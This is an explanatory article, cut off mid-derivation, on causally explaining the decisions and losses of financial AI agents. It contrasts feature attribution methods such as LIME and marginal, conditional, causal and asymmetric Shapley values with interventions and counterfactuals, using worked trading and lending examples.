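# Causal explanation of financial AI agents: from feature highlights to the causes of decisions and losses

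## What is a financial agent, and what counts as a cause of what it does?

A financial agent is a program that gathers information, calls tools and takes or proposes financial actions over several steps. It might sell a stock, approve a loan or pay an invoice. Most use a large language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text and, in many versions, images. The agent is the model together with the software around it, which fetches data, keeps records and passes orders to a broker or a bank.

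After a financial agent makes a bad trade, someone has to find out why. The usual tool is feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it contributed to the model's output. But an input can score high without having caused the agent to act. Causal explanation looks for what produced the decision, and tests each possible cause by changing it to see whether the decision changes. "Why" can also mean what moved the market, what made the agent act, or what caused the loss, and the answers often have little to do with each other.

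### One sale, step by step

Suppose an agent manages 1,000 shares in an airline, which its owner bought at $45 each. One morning the shares open at $52 and fall to $50, and the agent begins a run, which is one execution of the whole program. Each decision or tool call in the run is a step, and the stored record of the run is the trace.

The agent loads the morning's prices. It reads the headlines, one of which reports that the airline and its pilots' union have resumed pay talks. It also processes an image of a candlestick chart, which draws each day's opening, highest, lowest and closing price as one bar. It searches its memory for similar mornings and retrieves a note about a strike that cost the holding 9% last year. Then it calls a risk tool, an ordinary program that compares the size of the holding with the owner's limits, and the tool returns a warning that the holding is too large.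 The warning is false because the tool has counted the shares twice. The agent writes down its reasons, which mention the pay talks and the chart, and sends a single order to sell everything at whatever price buyers will pay. The order fills at an average of $49.20, and the shares close that day at $53.

The layout of this invented agent follows FinAgent, an early design that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Foundation Agent for Financial Trading*, built to trade one asset at a time by choosing to buy, sell or hold. FinAgent has five modules. A market intelligence module collects news, prices and financial reports, judges how each item bears on future prices and writes a summary. A "low-level reflection" module relates that summary to price movements, with the candlestick chart in view, while a "high-level reflection" module goes over past trades and how they turned out.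 A memory module stores and retrieves material for these modules. The decision module combines their output with the trader's preferences and with tools, among them conventional trading rules. In slightly simplified notation the last step is

action = D(LLM(φ(s, μ)))

where s is the state of the market, μ is everything that the other modules and the tools have produced, φ is the code that writes the prompt, LLM is the language model and D is the code that turns the model's reply into an order.

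The structure described by the formula makes causes harder to find. The market summary goes into the prompts of both reflection modules as well as the final prompt, so a single headline can influence the sale through at least three routes. If the memory module stores the summary, the headline can also affect decisions weeks later. Deleting the headline from the final prompt therefore does not remove its influence through the other routes. D is outside the model, so a bug there could turn "hold" into a sale even if the model worked correctly.

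Agent designs have changed since 2024. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies from a search that ran to 30 September 2026, and sorts the parts of an agent into perception, memory, reasoning and execution. Execution has become a separate subject, covering how software splits large orders, picks the trading venue and allows for delay and cost. Some systems divide the work among several models with separate roles. Others change their own strategy code as they operate, so the program that made a trade may no longer exist by the time someone investigates it.

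Xia and colleagues found that only 80 of the 185 studies both produced tradable actions and tested them in a closed loop, meaning a backtest on past data, a simulation or a live market. Of those 80, 47 report explicit transaction costs. The other 33 do not, so they leave out part of what could make a trade lose money.

Papers also differ in how they describe the reasons that agents write. Zhang and colleagues say that FinAgent's written reasoning fosters trust. Xia and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that an agent's reasons can faithfully reflect its execution only if it has structured decision logs and observations tied to real data. A faithful explanation here means one that names what produced the decision, whether or not it sounds plausible. The airline agent's reasons sound plausible but leave out the risk tool.

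Besides trading, financial agents handle lending and payments. A lending agent reads an application, bank statements and a credit file, calls a scoring model, and then approves the application, refuses it or passes it to a person. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in which 76% expect autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031, although SAS and Microsoft, which sell this kind of software, were partners in the research. A payment agent checks an invoice or a customer's instruction against its spending authority and sends the money. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, says agents can already manage payments and transact with other agents.

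### How much firms let agents do

The most detailed count of financial firms using AI agents comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey of its kind, conducted with the FCA and published on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main figures. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included the questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

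Most of these agents give advice. All 80% used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions (a firm can appear in several groups). Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. At most 9% used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to do so in the coming year. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

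So an agent that sells an airline holding without a person's approval is still unusual in British finance. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relays a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself. In the common arrangement, the agent proposes and a person acts, so an explanation has to cover both why the agent proposed the sale and why the person accepted it.

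The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. Hong Kong's securities regulator found a similar move towards agents in a survey of 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, 30% of respondents used agents and 25% were piloting them, and the uses included some trading-related work.

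Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that in Britain, 77% of firms rely on a deep technical understanding of AI systems they built themselves, but only 24% do so for systems from outside suppliers. This matters for explanation because a firm using a supplier's agent can usually change its inputs and observe its outputs, but often cannot inspect the model's internals.

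### What moved the market, the agent and the money

Suppose the airline's share price fell from $52 to $50 because a pension fund was selling a large block of shares to raise cash. The market cause, meaning what made the price move, was the fund's selling, and the pay talks had nothing to do with it.

The decision cause is what made the agent act as it did. Suppose the agent would have held the shares if the risk tool had returned no warning and the headline, chart and memory had been the same. Suppose it would also have sold on the warning even if the price had been flat and the headlines dull. Then the warning was the decision cause, and the double counting caused the warning.

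The loss cause is what made the action cost money, and whether it did depends on the comparison. The sale earned $4,200 over the purchase price but gave up $3,800 compared with holding until the close, and the owner is presumably angry about the forgone $3,800. Of that amount, $3,000 came from the price's recovery from $50 to $53 once the pension fund had finished. The other $800 was lost because one large order, sent when few buyers were quoting, pushed the price down to $49.20.

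Each answer calls for a different repair. Fixing the double counting would have prevented the sale, but it would not save the $800 on the next sale that is necessary. Splitting the order would have saved the $800 but not changed the decision. Information about the pension fund might have helped somebody predict the recovery, but it would not explain why this agent sold. The causes can also coincide, which makes it easy to forget that the questions are separate. If an airline announces that its profits have collapsed, the announcement can lower the price, trigger the sale and make the sale a good one.

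### Seeing, setting and asking what would have happened

The claim that the agent "would have held" without the warning was an assumption of the story. An investigator has to establish it from evidence, and evidence comes in several strengths. Suppose the owner has records of 1,000 earlier mornings, half of them in a rough market and half in a calm one:

| Market | Warning from the risk tool | Mornings | Sales |
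|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | Yes | 450 | 405 |
| Rough | No | 50 | 35 |
| Calm | Yes | 50 | 15 |
| Calm | No | 450 | 45 |

Observation means recording how often events occur together. The agent sold on 420 of the 500 mornings with a warning (84%) and on 80 of the 500 without one (16%), so the warning appears to raise the chance of a sale by 68 percentage points.

Most of that gap comes from market conditions rather than from the warning. A rough market sets off the risk tool and also fills the agent's other inputs with falling prices and gloomy headlines. The market is then a confounder, a common cause that can make two variables move together even though neither affects the other. For example, a jump in the oil price can pull down the shares of two airlines on the same day, though neither airline affected the other. In the table, the warning does have some effect of its own, but the confounder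 makes that effect look larger than it is.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so its usual causes no longer affect it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x). Under do(warning = yes), somebody plants a warning in the tool's reply every morning, whatever the market is doing. The agent then sells on 90% of the rough mornings and 30% of the calm ones, or 600 sales in 1,000 mornings. Under do(warning = no), the rates are 70% and 10%, or 400 sales, so the real effect of the warning is 20 percentage points. We can calculate this from the table only if the state of the market is the sole confounder. Otherwise, somebody has to run the agent with planted replies.

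A counterfactual concerns one particular case: would the agent have sold on this very morning, had the tool stayed silent? An average over 1,000 mornings does not answer that. For this one needs a structural causal model, a set of equations that says how each variable is produced from its direct causes and background noise. Write R = 1 for a rough market, W = 1 for a warning and S = 1 for a sale. One model that reproduces the table is:

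- R is 1 or 0 with equal chance.
- W = 1 if V < 0.1 + 0.8R.
- S = 1 if U < 0.1 + 0.2W + 0.6R.

V and U are noise, independent of each other and of R, and each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. U stands for everything else that affects the sale, including the randomness in how a language model picks its words. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, which here gives R → W, R → S and W → S. The intervention do(W = 0) replaces the equation for W with W = 0, which removes the arrow from R to W and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

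The market as a whole was calm on the morning of the sale (only the airline's shares had slipped), so R = 0. There was a warning and the agent sold, so U must have been below 0.3. To find the counterfactual, we set W to 0 and keep U as it was. The agent still sells if U is below 0.1, which has a one in three chance. Otherwise it holds, so there is a two in three chance that the warning made the difference. On a rough morning, the same reasoning gives only 0.2/0.9, or 22%, because the agent would probably have sold anyway. The average effect of a warning is 20 points in both kinds of market, but a warning that preceded a sale is much more likely to have made the difference in a calm market.

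The two-in-three figure depends on the equation for S, which assumes that a warning never prevents a sale. The table cannot show whether that is true. Suppose instead that, in a calm market, the agent sells when U is below 0.3 if there is a warning, and when U is above 0.9 if there is none. The rates are still 30% and 10%, so no experiment on average behaviour could distinguish the two models. But in the second model, none of the calm-market sales that followed a warning would have happened without it. Perfect experiments could therefore only place the probability that the sale depended on the warning between 67% and 100%. Narrowing that range requires knowing more about how the agent works or what U was that morning. Even the 20-point difference would be wrong if the slide in the airline's own shares had helped to set off the tool, because U and W would then share a cause.

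### Causes that work together, and causes that back each other up

So far the test has been to change one thing and see whether the outcome changes. Two common patterns confuse it.

The $800 loss had a joint cause, meaning two factors that produced it only together. The shares would have sold for about $50 if the agent had split its order into small pieces, or if the usual number of buyers had been present for the single large order. Removing either factor saves the whole $800, so adding the two savings gives $1,600, twice the money that was lost. A statement such as "the order size cost $800" is therefore true but misleading on its own.

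Overdetermination is the reverse, where two factors are each sufficient for an outcome. Suppose a lending agent refuses anyone who earns less than $30,000 or has defaulted in the past year, and an applicant fails both tests. The agent would still refuse if either the low income or the default were removed on its own. An investigator who changes one input at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters, even though together they explain the refusal entirely.

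In a structural causal model, the two cases differ in how the conditions are joined. The extra cost arises if the order is large *and* buyers are few, while the refusal follows if income is low *or* there is a recent default. This is easy to see from the equations. Without them, an investigator has to try changing inputs in combination, and an agent with 20 inputs has 190 pairs of inputs and more than a million subsets.

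## What do feature highlights measure, and when do they mislead?

Feature attribution gives the investigator one score per input instead of a long list of combinations. Software usually displays these scores as bars or coloured text. Researchers developed the method for predictive models, such as a credit model that turns a loan application into a probability of default. A lending agent can call such a model as a tool, and it is easier to see what the scores mean for that model than for a whole agent.

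LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is one of the two best-known methods. It makes many altered copies of one application, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more in the fit. Each feature's weight in the formula is its score.

These scores depend on how far the copies differ from the original. Suppose a model refuses everyone with more than $20,000 of debt, and an applicant owes $30,000. If LIME changes the debt by a few hundred dollars, the model still refuses every copy and debt scores zero. If it changes the debt by up to $15,000, debt gets a large score. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the choice of how far to vary the inputs among five assumptions that users of attribution rarely see. For Shapley attribution, the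 other well-known method, they think the most consequential choice is often how to treat missing features.

### The Shapley formula

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his formula in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as the players, and the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction as the payout. A value function, v(S), gives the model's output when we know only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is then

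φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i.

The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is the change in output when i is added to the features in S. So the formula gives the average change in output when i is added, taken over all the orders in which the features can be added. With two features there are two orders, and each counts for half.

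*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024), written at the lender Capital One, lists four conditions that only the Shapley formula satisfies together. The scores must add up to the whole payout. A player who never changes the payout must score zero, and two players who contribute equally to every group must get equal scores. When two games are combined, a player's score must be the sum of that player's scores in each.

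Shapley values follow rules for dividing a total fairly, and a fair division can hide how the causes work. The airline agent lost $800 through a large order and a shortage of buyers. The first factor added to the calculation contributes nothing and the second contributes $800, so on average each gets $400. For the applicant with both a low income and a recent default, the first factor added produces the refusal and the second contributes nothing, so each again gets half. Shapley values do not distinguish the joint cause from the overdetermined one, so an investigator cannot tell from them whether removing one factor would have prevented the outcome.

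Each extra feature doubles the number of sets of features, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical. SHAP, the method and software that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, samples the sets or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

### What it means to leave a feature out

A credit model cannot normally run on half an application, so v(S) has to fill in the missing half somehow. There are two common ways to do it. The conditional version averages the model's output over the applicants who share this applicant's values for the features in S:

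v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The marginal version keeps this applicant's values for the features in S, and takes the other values from applicants drawn at random, whether or not they resemble this one:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here f is the model, x is this applicant's data, X is a random applicant's data, and E means the average. The two versions agree when the features are independent of each other.

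Suppose a credit model reads X1, which is 1 if the applicant recently missed a payment, and outputs exactly that number. The application also records X2, which is 1 if the applicant has lost a job, but the model never reads it. Each feature is 1 for half of all applicants, and the two agree 90% of the time. For an applicant with both equal to 1, the values are:

| Features we know | Conditional v(S) | Marginal v(S) |
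|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missed payment | 1 | 1 |
| Job loss | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ in one row. Of the applicants who have lost a job, 90% have missed a payment, so the conditional average is 0.9. For the marginal average, we write "job loss" into randomly chosen applications, which changes nothing because the model does not read that entry. The marginal Shapley values are

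φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5
φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the conditional ones are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.3
φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2

The conditional version gives job loss two fifths of the credit, although changing that entry never alters the output. Job loss's credit grows with the correlation, from zero when the features agree half the time to 0.25 when they always agree. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the case where they always agree. Both features then get 0.25, so the scores don't show which one the model reads.

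This is consistent with the rule that a player who never changes the payout gets nothing, because the rule applies to v, not to the model. Learning about the job loss changes the output we expect, even though the job loss does not change the output itself.

That expectation is also the argument for the conditional version. Rozenfeld cites several researchers who prefer it, and others who would choose by purpose, using the marginal version to be "true to the model" and the conditional version to be "true to the data". Rozenfeld rejects this compromise. With two features, the conditional score is the average of the scores under two opposite causal stories, one in which job loss leads to missed payments and one in which missed payments lead to job loss. The correlation is the only basis for either story. I think the conditional score still has some use, since a lender may well want to know which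 facts predict a refusal, but it is a poor account of how the model reached one.

The marginal version can also mislead, because mixing one applicant's values with another's can produce people who could not exist, such as a 14-year-old with a driving licence (Rozenfeld's example) or a borrower with no credit history and three missed payments. The training data contain no such cases, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, but it is still included in the average. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use the marginal method by default, and that this can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features.

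A reader of the chart is unlikely to notice the impossible applicants behind it. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts compared several versions and gave the highest clarity rating to one that samples every missing feature separately, which creates even more impossible applicants.

### The case for marginal attribution

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version on causal grounds. They separate the true facts about a person from the numbers that somebody feeds into the model. In ordinary use the two are equal, but an investigator can change the numbers and leave the person alone. For the model's output Y, they show that

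E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Marginal Shapley values therefore already rest on interventions in Pearl's sense. The only causal assumption they need is that a program's inputs cause its output, which is true of any program. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and used the marginal one as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with the marginal average.

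They also ran experiments on linear models, in which each feature's contribution is its coefficient times its distance from the average. Marginal scores came closer to this benchmark than conditional ones, on simulated data and smartphone measurements of human activity. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the marginal formula calculates exactly this benchmark for a linear model. The argument about interventions is the better reason to accept their conclusion.

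The argument supports conclusions only about the model. In the two-feature example, losing a job may well be why the applicant missed the payment. The marginal score of zero is correct because the model does not read that entry, but it does not show what went wrong in the applicant's life. Likewise, a trading model may respond strongly to a headline that had no effect on the share price. Marginal attribution can help find the decision cause, but it does not identify the market cause or the loss cause.

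Even for the decision, a correct score may not be the number an investigator needs. In the earlier model of the airline agent, the chance of a sale is 0.1, plus 0.2 if there is a warning, plus 0.6 if the market is rough. On the calm morning of the sale, the marginal Shapley values are +0.1 for the warning and −0.3 for the calm market. Planting a warning raises the chance of a sale by 0.2. The Shapley value is half as large because it compares this morning with an average one, and half of all mornings already have a warning. The probability that this particular sale depended on the warning is a third quantity, which was two in three under that model. An investigator who looked only for the longest bar would pick the calm market, which made the sale less likely.

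### Features with a misleading sign

A score can also have the opposite sign to the one a reader expects. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate a blood test for diabetes in which the patient has ignored instructions and eaten breakfast. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes (15% do) and U is random noise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent of each other in this simulation, and each raises the reading.

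Large breakfasts nevertheless get negative Shapley values, as though they protected against diabetes. This is because breakfast size helps to interpret the reading. By their equation, a patient with a reading of 133 has about a 96% chance of diabetes if C was 40, but about a 3% chance if C was 80, because the larger breakfast accounts for much of the rise. A good model therefore has to lower its estimate for a given reading as the breakfast gets bigger.

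Statisticians call a feature like breakfast a suppressor. It carries no information about diabetes by itself, but it lets the model remove noise from a feature that does. More generally, when two independent causes have a common effect, knowing the effect makes the causes informative about each other. Martin and Haufe find that this can reverse the sign of a real risk factor's score. In a second simulation, a high body mass index goes with a higher risk of diabetes, but the index gets a negative score when the model also includes two blood-sugar measurements that body mass affects.

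Switching to marginal attribution would not fix the breakfast example. A model that has learned the equation lowers its output when someone raises C and holds G fixed, so intervening on the model's inputs gives the same negative sign. The score describes the model correctly, but it is a mistake to read it as a fact about patients. Martin and Haufe's remedy requires a causal graph of the patient as well as the model.

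The same pattern can occur in lending. Suppose an applicant's bank balance has fallen sharply, which could be due to financial trouble or to buying a car. If the applicant recently bought a car, the fall is less likely to indicate trouble, so a good credit model lowers its estimate of the risk. The purchase then gets a score that indicates lower risk, but this is no reason to advise applicants to buy cars.

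### Features that could not have changed the decision

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise an objection to Shapley values that holds even when features are independent. The conditional and marginal versions agree in that case, so the objection applies to both. The paper calls a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision, and looks for cases where Shapley values conflict with this definition.

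One of their examples can be restated as a lending decision. Suppose a bank approves existing customers if their repayment record is good, and new customers if their outside credit score is good. Each of the three facts (whether the applicant is an existing customer, has a good record and has a good outside score) is equally likely to be true or false. The bank refuses an existing customer with a bad record and a good outside score. The first two facts guarantee the refusal, so the outside score is irrelevant, but it still gets a Shapley value of 1/8.

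The 1/8 comes from orderings in which we learn the outside score before the customer type. If we know nothing else, a good score raises the chance of approval from one half to three quarters. That increase holds for applicants in general but has no bearing on this one.

The opposite error occurs for an existing customer whose record and outside score are both good. The bank approves the application, and being an existing customer with a good record is enough to guarantee approval. But being an existing customer gets a Shapley value of zero. Adding that feature just after the good record raises the chance of approval by 25 percentage points, and adding it just after the good outside score lowers the chance by the same amount, so the contributions cancel.

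To see how common such cases are, Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 possible yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. For at least one input, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score in 99.67% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 61.72%, and a relevant feature gets zero in 11.90%. These percentages include functions where the problem occurs for only one of the 16 possible inputs. Across all 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in 105,184, or about one in ten. That is still too many for anyone who has to explain a particular refusal.

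They also trained decision trees on six public datasets and found such reversals in between 3% and 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. The SHAP software added errors of its own, and its feature ranking matched that of the exact Shapley values in only 3.53% of 3,200 cases. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) later proved that an irrelevant feature can receive the largest score.

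The 2023 paper concludes from these results that Shapley values should be rejected altogether, and argues that a corrected version would probably take too long to compute for some kinds of model. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the fault only to the value functions that researchers have used so far, including the marginal one that Janzing and colleagues defend. Huang and Marques-Silva now take this view as well. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates the fault with a two-feature model. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. If both features are 1, the first alone determines the output, yet it gets a score of zero while the second gets 0.25.

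The first feature's Shapley value is zero because v(S) is an average. Learning that feature raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 in one order and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 in the other, so the two changes cancel. Létoffé and colleagues would replace the average with a value function based on whether the known features guarantee the prediction, which suits the question of what settled one decision. The ordinary Shapley value instead measures how each feature shifts the expected output as the features become known, and the counterexamples do not show that it measures this incorrectly.

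### A test on simulated financial data

Highlights are hard to check against real financial data because the true causes are rarely known. *Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* (May 2025) uses simulated data, where they are known. The paper is a preprint posted without peer review, and its results come from a single random seed, so the numbers below are suggestive at best.

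The preprint covers three tasks, each with two features that cause the outcome. In asset pricing, the model predicts stock returns from two causes and three features that only share a confounder with returns, such as market sentiment. In credit risk, it predicts default from two kinds of borrower behaviour and two proxies that correlate with default through social and economic conditions. In fraud detection, two features are real signs of fraud and two are consequences of it, such as the bank locking the account.

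The detailed results are for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The main measure is the fraction of the two highest-scoring features that are true causes. SHAP averages 0.984 across the three tasks, and XGBoost's built-in importance score reaches 1.000. Three methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs, average only 0.471.

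The gradient figures probably mean nothing. All three methods score the same on every task, and those scores are close to what random guessing would give (0.4 with five features and 0.5 with four). A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the identical scores look like placeholders.

SHAP's high score seems to contradict the preprint's title, but the simulations favor SHAP. The true causes are among the model's inputs, and the model explains 95% of the variation in stock returns, so it probably relies little on proxies. Real trading models often don't have the true cause among their inputs, just as the airline agent had no information about the pension fund's selling. Every highlight must then fall on something other than the cause.

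The average scores also show a larger problem than the rankings do. In fraud detection, SHAP gives a true cause only 3.2 times the weight of a consequence, even though a consequence cannot have caused the fraud. By comparison, a true cause gets 4.0 times the weight of a misleading feature in asset pricing and 4.4 times in credit risk.

### Which debugging tasks attribution can handle

Marginal attribution is often enough for questions about the model itself. A developer may want to know whether a model uses an input it should not, such as an applicant's ethnicity or a meaningless file number. If the exact marginal score is not zero, the model depends on that input, but an estimate from sampled sets may differ from zero by chance. A zero for one applicant does not rule the input out, because contributions can cancel, as they did for the bank's existing customer. The developer therefore also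 has to look at many applicants or vary the input directly.

Decisions can be unfair even if a feature's marginal score is zero for every applicant. If X2 in the two-feature example recorded ethnicity instead of job loss, the model would not use it, but its output would still match it 90% of the time. In that case, the conditional score of 0.2 would be a more useful warning than the marginal score.

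Attribution can also expose a model's use of information that will not be available when the model is in use. For example, a large score for the account lock shows the developer that the fraud model relies on something that happens after the fraud. Attribution may also reveal faults in the data supply. If a supplier starts reporting incomes in cents instead of dollars, the scores for income may change abruptly in every application from that day on.

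Developers can also compare scores before and after retraining a model, provided they keep the attribution method and its settings the same. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). If a developer changed both the method and the model, either could explain a shift in the scores. Sarpong and Commey therefore want anyone who publishes attributions to report the assumptions behind them, and they offer a ten-item checklist for this.

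None of these tasks traces causes further back than the model's inputs. For the airline agent, marginal attribution could show that the language model responded to the warning in its prompt, but the developer would still have to inspect the risk tool to find out that the tool had counted the shares twice.

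## How does a causal graph change the attribution?

To trace causes further back than a model's inputs, an investigator needs a causal graph of what produces those inputs, with arrows, for example, from job loss to missed payments or from a rough market to the risk tool's warning. We assume for now that the investigator already has such a graph, since learning one from data is a separate and harder problem. Researchers have proposed several ways to combine the graph with Shapley values, and these answer different questions.

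### Changing the borrower instead of the form

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, put the graph into the value function:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

We set the features in S to this applicant's values, generate the other features from the graph, and average the model's output. The rest of the Shapley formula is unchanged.

Janzing and colleagues also started from do(), but they change only an entry on the application form. Heskes and colleagues change the fact about the applicant, so a lost job can lead to a missed payment, which also changes the model's input. A causal Shapley value therefore measures how far a fact about the applicant, together with its consequences, moves the model's output. Because this is an effect on the output, a lender cannot read it as a cause of default.

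Adding feature i to the set S can change the output in two ways. The model may read the new value of i, which is the direct effect:

E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S) ] − E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The features we have not yet set may also respond to i, which is the indirect effect:

E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S, X_i = x_i) ] − E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total change. Averaging each effect over all feature orders splits the Shapley value into a direct and an indirect part. Marginal scores contain only the direct part.

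For the airline agent on the calm morning of the sale, the marginal scores were +0.1 for the warning and −0.3 for the calm market, while the causal scores are +0.14 and −0.34. A calm market makes a warning less likely (10% instead of 50%), which lowers the chance of a sale by another 0.08. This effect counts in only one of the two orders, so it adds half that amount, −0.04, to the market's score. The warning gains the same 0.04 because a warning is more unusual on a calm morning than on an average one.

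Heskes and colleagues find a similar shift in bike-rental data from Washington, D.C. They compare two days at about 13°C, one in October and one in December. The marginal scores are nearly the same for both predictions because the temperature is the same. With causal scores, part of the attribution goes to season, because 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

### Three graphs that fit the same data

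The earlier credit model reads the missed payment and ignores the job loss, although the two agree for 90% of applicants. For an applicant with both, the scores have to add up to 0.5. At least three causal stories produce exactly these data:

- Job loss causes missed payments. Of the people who lose a job, 90% miss a payment, against 10% of the others.
- A recession causes both. It hits half of the applicants, and raises the chance of each misfortune from about 5% to about 95%.
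- Missed payments cause job loss, perhaps because employers check credit records. Of the people who miss a payment, 90% lose their job, against 10% of the others.

The value functions differ only in v(job loss). In the first story, making someone lose a job raises the chance of a missed payment to 0.9, so the causal Shapley values are

job loss = ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2
missed payment = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.3

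Job loss's score is entirely indirect, and the missed payment's score is entirely direct. In the other two stories, making someone lose a job doesn't change the payment record, so v(job loss) stays at 0.5, job loss gets a score of 0 and the missed payment gets 0.5.

Collecting more applications with the same two columns would not help to choose between attributions of 0.2 and 0. Each number depends on an assumption about what causes what in borrowers' lives, and the chart should state which assumption was made.

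In the first story, the causal scores equal the earlier conditional scores only because the model ignores job loss. If the output were 0.8 times the missed payment plus 0.2 times the job loss, the conditional version would give job loss 0.22 and the causal version would give it 0.26, of which 0.10 is direct. The conditional version also treats the missed payment as evidence that the applicant lost a job, so it credits the payment with part of the job loss's effect.

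### Putting causes before their effects

The ordinary Shapley formula averages over all orders of adding the features, including orders in which an effect comes before its cause. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user weight the orders:

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(features up to and including i) − v(features before i) ]

The sum runs over every order π, and the weights w(π) add up to 1. The user favours root causes by giving weight only to orders that put known causes before their effects. The rule that features which contribute equally get equal scores then no longer holds, but the other three Shapley rules still do.

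If job loss causes the missed payment, only one order remains. Job loss gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the missed payment gets the remaining 0.1. The asymmetric score thus measures how much a feature adds to what its causes already told us. Here are the scores for job loss under each story (the missed payment gets the rest of the 0.5):

| Story | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
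| Job loss causes missed payment | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Recession causes both | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Missed payment causes job loss | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The asymmetric score in the recession row is hard to defend. Neither feature causes the other, so both orders count. Frye and colleagues also use the conditional value function, which credits job loss for its correlation with the payment. Heskes and colleagues make this objection and point out that restricting the orders and using do() are independent choices. An investigator can do both, which lowers the score in that row to 0.

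Frye and colleagues tested their method on American census data, with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, whose order they left open. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network also uses.

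Reversing the order can test for discrimination. In simulated university admissions, Frye and colleagues put the applicant's choice of department first and gender second. Gender scored zero when it affected admission only through the department, and above zero when men also benefited from unrecorded referrals. A lender could likewise put repayment history before ethnicity if it can justify repayment history as a legitimate ground for refusal.

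### Trouble with joint causes

Restricting the orders in which factors are added can give odd results when two factors work together. The airline agent lost $800 because it sent one large sell order while buyers were scarce. Buyers were already scarce when the agent sent the sell order, so scarcity comes first and gets none of the loss, while the sell order gets all $800. The opposite happens for the applicant refused over a low income and a recent default. If the low income came first, it gets the whole refusal and the default gets nothing. In both cases the two factors had equal roles, and their scores differ only because of timing.

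Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, study this problem in general. They measure how much of the variance in an outcome each feature accounts for. Suppose X₁ and Y are independent with the same bell-shaped distribution, and

X₂ = X₁ + 2Y
T = (X₁ + X₂)² = 4(X₁ + Y)²

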